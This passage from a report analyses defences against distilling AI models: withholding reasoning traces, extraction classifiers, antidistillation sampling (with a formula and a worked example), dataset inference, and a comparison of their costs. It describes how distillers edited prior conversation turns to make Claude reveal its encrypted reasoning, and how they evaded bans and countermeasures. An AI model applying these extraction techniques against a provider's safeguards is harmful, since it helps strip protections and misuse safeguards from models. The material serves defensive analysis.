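Distillers particularly want reasoning traces. To measure how much difference these make, Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. According to 许, students trained on the full traces scored 80.4 per cent, while those trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent and so had about 44 per cent more failures. 许 gives no score for the student model before distillation, so the comparison doesn't show how much a distiller still gains from summaries.

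Anthropic's programming interface returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks. The customer's program sends these back with each new message so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Some distillers edited the part of the conversation that came before a block to make Claude print the block's contents. Under a change called preserved thinking, the interface checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they differ, the interface returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this option, removes the block. The check applies to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on several recent models, and to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On some models, only the account that created a block, or one linked to it, can use the block, so a distiller can't simply move its collected conversations to a new account after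 a ban.

Anthropic has also added a two-stage classifier, with a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent, to detect attempts to extract the reasoning. Anthropic sets tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged for the requests it blocks.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, on "early evidence", that its defences together cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower claim, that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The figure therefore doesn't show that they collect 90 per cent fewer final answers or summaries. It is also the company's own estimate, and a provider can count only the extraction it recognises, so a campaign that used a route unknown to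 the provider would make the defences look better than they are.

OpenAI reported similar progress in November. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in the company's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI chose the attacks, so these rates don't measure how much real distillers obtain.

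Withholding reasoning affects honest developers more than a distortion-free watermark does. Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary, or add reminders and change the available tools partway through. Developers may have to rebuild these features under preserved thinking. Removing the affected blocks keeps a program running, but Anthropic warns that it can significantly increase output tokens, which the developer pays for. O'Shei objects more broadly that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it is often the first sign that an automated agent is going wrong. The harm from hiding it is hard to measure because it consists of mistakes that someone would otherwise have caught earlier.

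It is less clear how long the protection lasts. Chang and colleagues argue that concealing the traces doesn't prevent distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that look effective straight after distillation fail once the developer trains the student further by reinforcement learning. It did not test watermarks. In OpenAI's experiments on programming and defensive security, by contrast, students given exact traces still outperformed those given summaries after a light round of reinforcement learning. The different tasks and amounts of training may explain the disagreement.

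Distillers can also turn to a provider with weaker defences. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), reports in October alleged that the two companies had used GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train newer models after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. If the reports are right, Anthropic's safeguards succeeded partly by diverting distillers to OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra was the model that revealed its reasoning in more than half of the internal tests.

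### Altering the answers to spoil training

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to make the teacher's reasoning less useful as training data. Like Xu and colleagues' later watermark, it uses a small stand-in for the student, the proxy. The owner makes a second copy of the proxy and moves its weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics. If q is the first copy's probability for a token and q⁻ is the worsened copy's, the program adds roughly

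λ(log q⁻ − log q)

to the teacher's score for that token, where λ sets the strength. Tokens that the worsened copy prefers gain probability. To a first approximation, they are also the tokens that would do the most damage if a student trained on them.

Suppose the teacher and the proxy both give "salty" a probability of 0.40 and "hot" 0.35, and the worsened copy gives "salty" 0.36 and "hot" 0.385. At λ = 5, "hot" becomes about 2.4 times as probable as "salty", although it was less probable before. One such change is harmless, but a student trained on many of them learns the task less well.

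On GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset, students learned much less from altered traces than from ordinary ones when the teachers were equally accurate. However, the researchers matched the teachers' accuracy by raising the ordinary teacher's temperature, which causes mistakes. Altering the traces therefore gave a better trade-off than adding randomness, but the altered teacher may still have been less accurate than an ordinary one at its best setting.

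A provider could limit the harm by altering only the answers to suspected distillers, as the agencies recommend. A customer whom the provider wrongly suspects would then get worse answers, which are harder to notice and appeal against than a closed account. The agencies also report that distillers use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Altering the answers leaves no evidence for a later dispute unless the provider also adds a watermark.

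### Testing for the training texts without a watermark

Dataset inference applies the idea behind membership inference to a whole collection of texts. The owner measures how well the suspect predicts each recorded answer, does the same for comparable answers that nobody has received, and tests whether the averages differ. The difference for any single text may be too small to notice. If it averages d standard deviations, the owner needs about

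n = 2z² / d²

texts in each group to reach a given z-score. For d = 0.05 and z = 4, that is 12,800.

This doesn't reduce quality for honest customers, because the provider doesn't change its answers. Unlike a watermark test, it can also be used on text sold before any watermark existed, such as the Claude answers behind the accusations of February and June, if the provider kept them.

The method usually needs the suspect's probabilities. Like the membership inference test that Sander and colleagues tried, it also needs a much cleaner record of what the competitor used than a watermark test does. The two groups of texts must differ only in whether the suspect could have trained on them. If the recorded questions were easier than the new ones, a model that had never trained on the recorded answers would still predict them better, and the test would wrongly implicate it. The owner can reduce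 this risk by having the same version of the teacher answer the recorded questions again.

| | What it prevents | Cost to ordinary users | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Nothing directly | Little with a distortion-free design, though some programming scores fell | That a model's word choices are linked to the key |
| Watching accounts | Some collection, while it is under way | More identity checks, and some wrongly closed accounts | Who asked, what they asked and when |
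| Withholding reasoning | Most recognised extraction of full traces | Less insight into the model's work, and changes to some programs | Records of attempts to extract the reasoning |
| Altering answers | Some of the student's learning | Worse answers, for everyone or for those wrongly suspected | None by itself |
| Dataset inference | Nothing directly | None in quality, but the provider has to keep answers | That a model predicts the recorded answers unusually well |

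### Where to spend the effort

The argument for putting access first is that a withheld answer can't improve the student, while a marked answer improves it as much as an unmarked one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, notes that a student's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the distiller obtains.

Access controls also act earlier than watermarks. An owner can test a competitor's model for a watermark only once the model is available, and if the competitor has published the weights, no court can recall every copy. Anthropic's main concern is that distilled models lack the original's safeguards against misuse, and proving where a model came from would not restore them.

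But access controls cost the provider more. According to 许, Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. Anthropic acknowledges that doing nothing is easier for a provider, because distillers are paying customers. It urges other developers and platforms to build similar defences, since one company's work achieves little if distillers can go elsewhere. A provider that doubts its competitors will follow has less reason to bear the cost.

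Watermarking takes much less extra work for a provider that already has to mark its text under EU law. It mainly has to choose a design that student models learn, keep the keys and records, and run the tests. The watermark gives the provider evidence about training, which account records don't contain. It also stays in the text if a customer resells it or a distiller gets past every access control.

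The two defences can work against each other, though. By Lambert's estimate, if a provider had blocked 99 per cent of the MiniMax and Moonshot traffic, at least 1.5 billion tokens would still have got through. That is about nine times as many as Gu and colleagues used in their main experiments, and plenty for a student to learn a watermark from if it trains on little else. But a developer that receives less of the teacher's text will probably make up the difference with text from other sources, and WM-Basin fails when only a small share of the training traces carries the mark. As access controls improve, the owner will therefore depend more on the open-weight test.

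A provider that withholds its model's reasoning also has to decide whether to watermark it. A rule that applies only to the text customers see could leave the full reasoning traces unmarked. If a distiller extracted those traces, the student model would learn from the provider's most valuable text without picking up the watermark.
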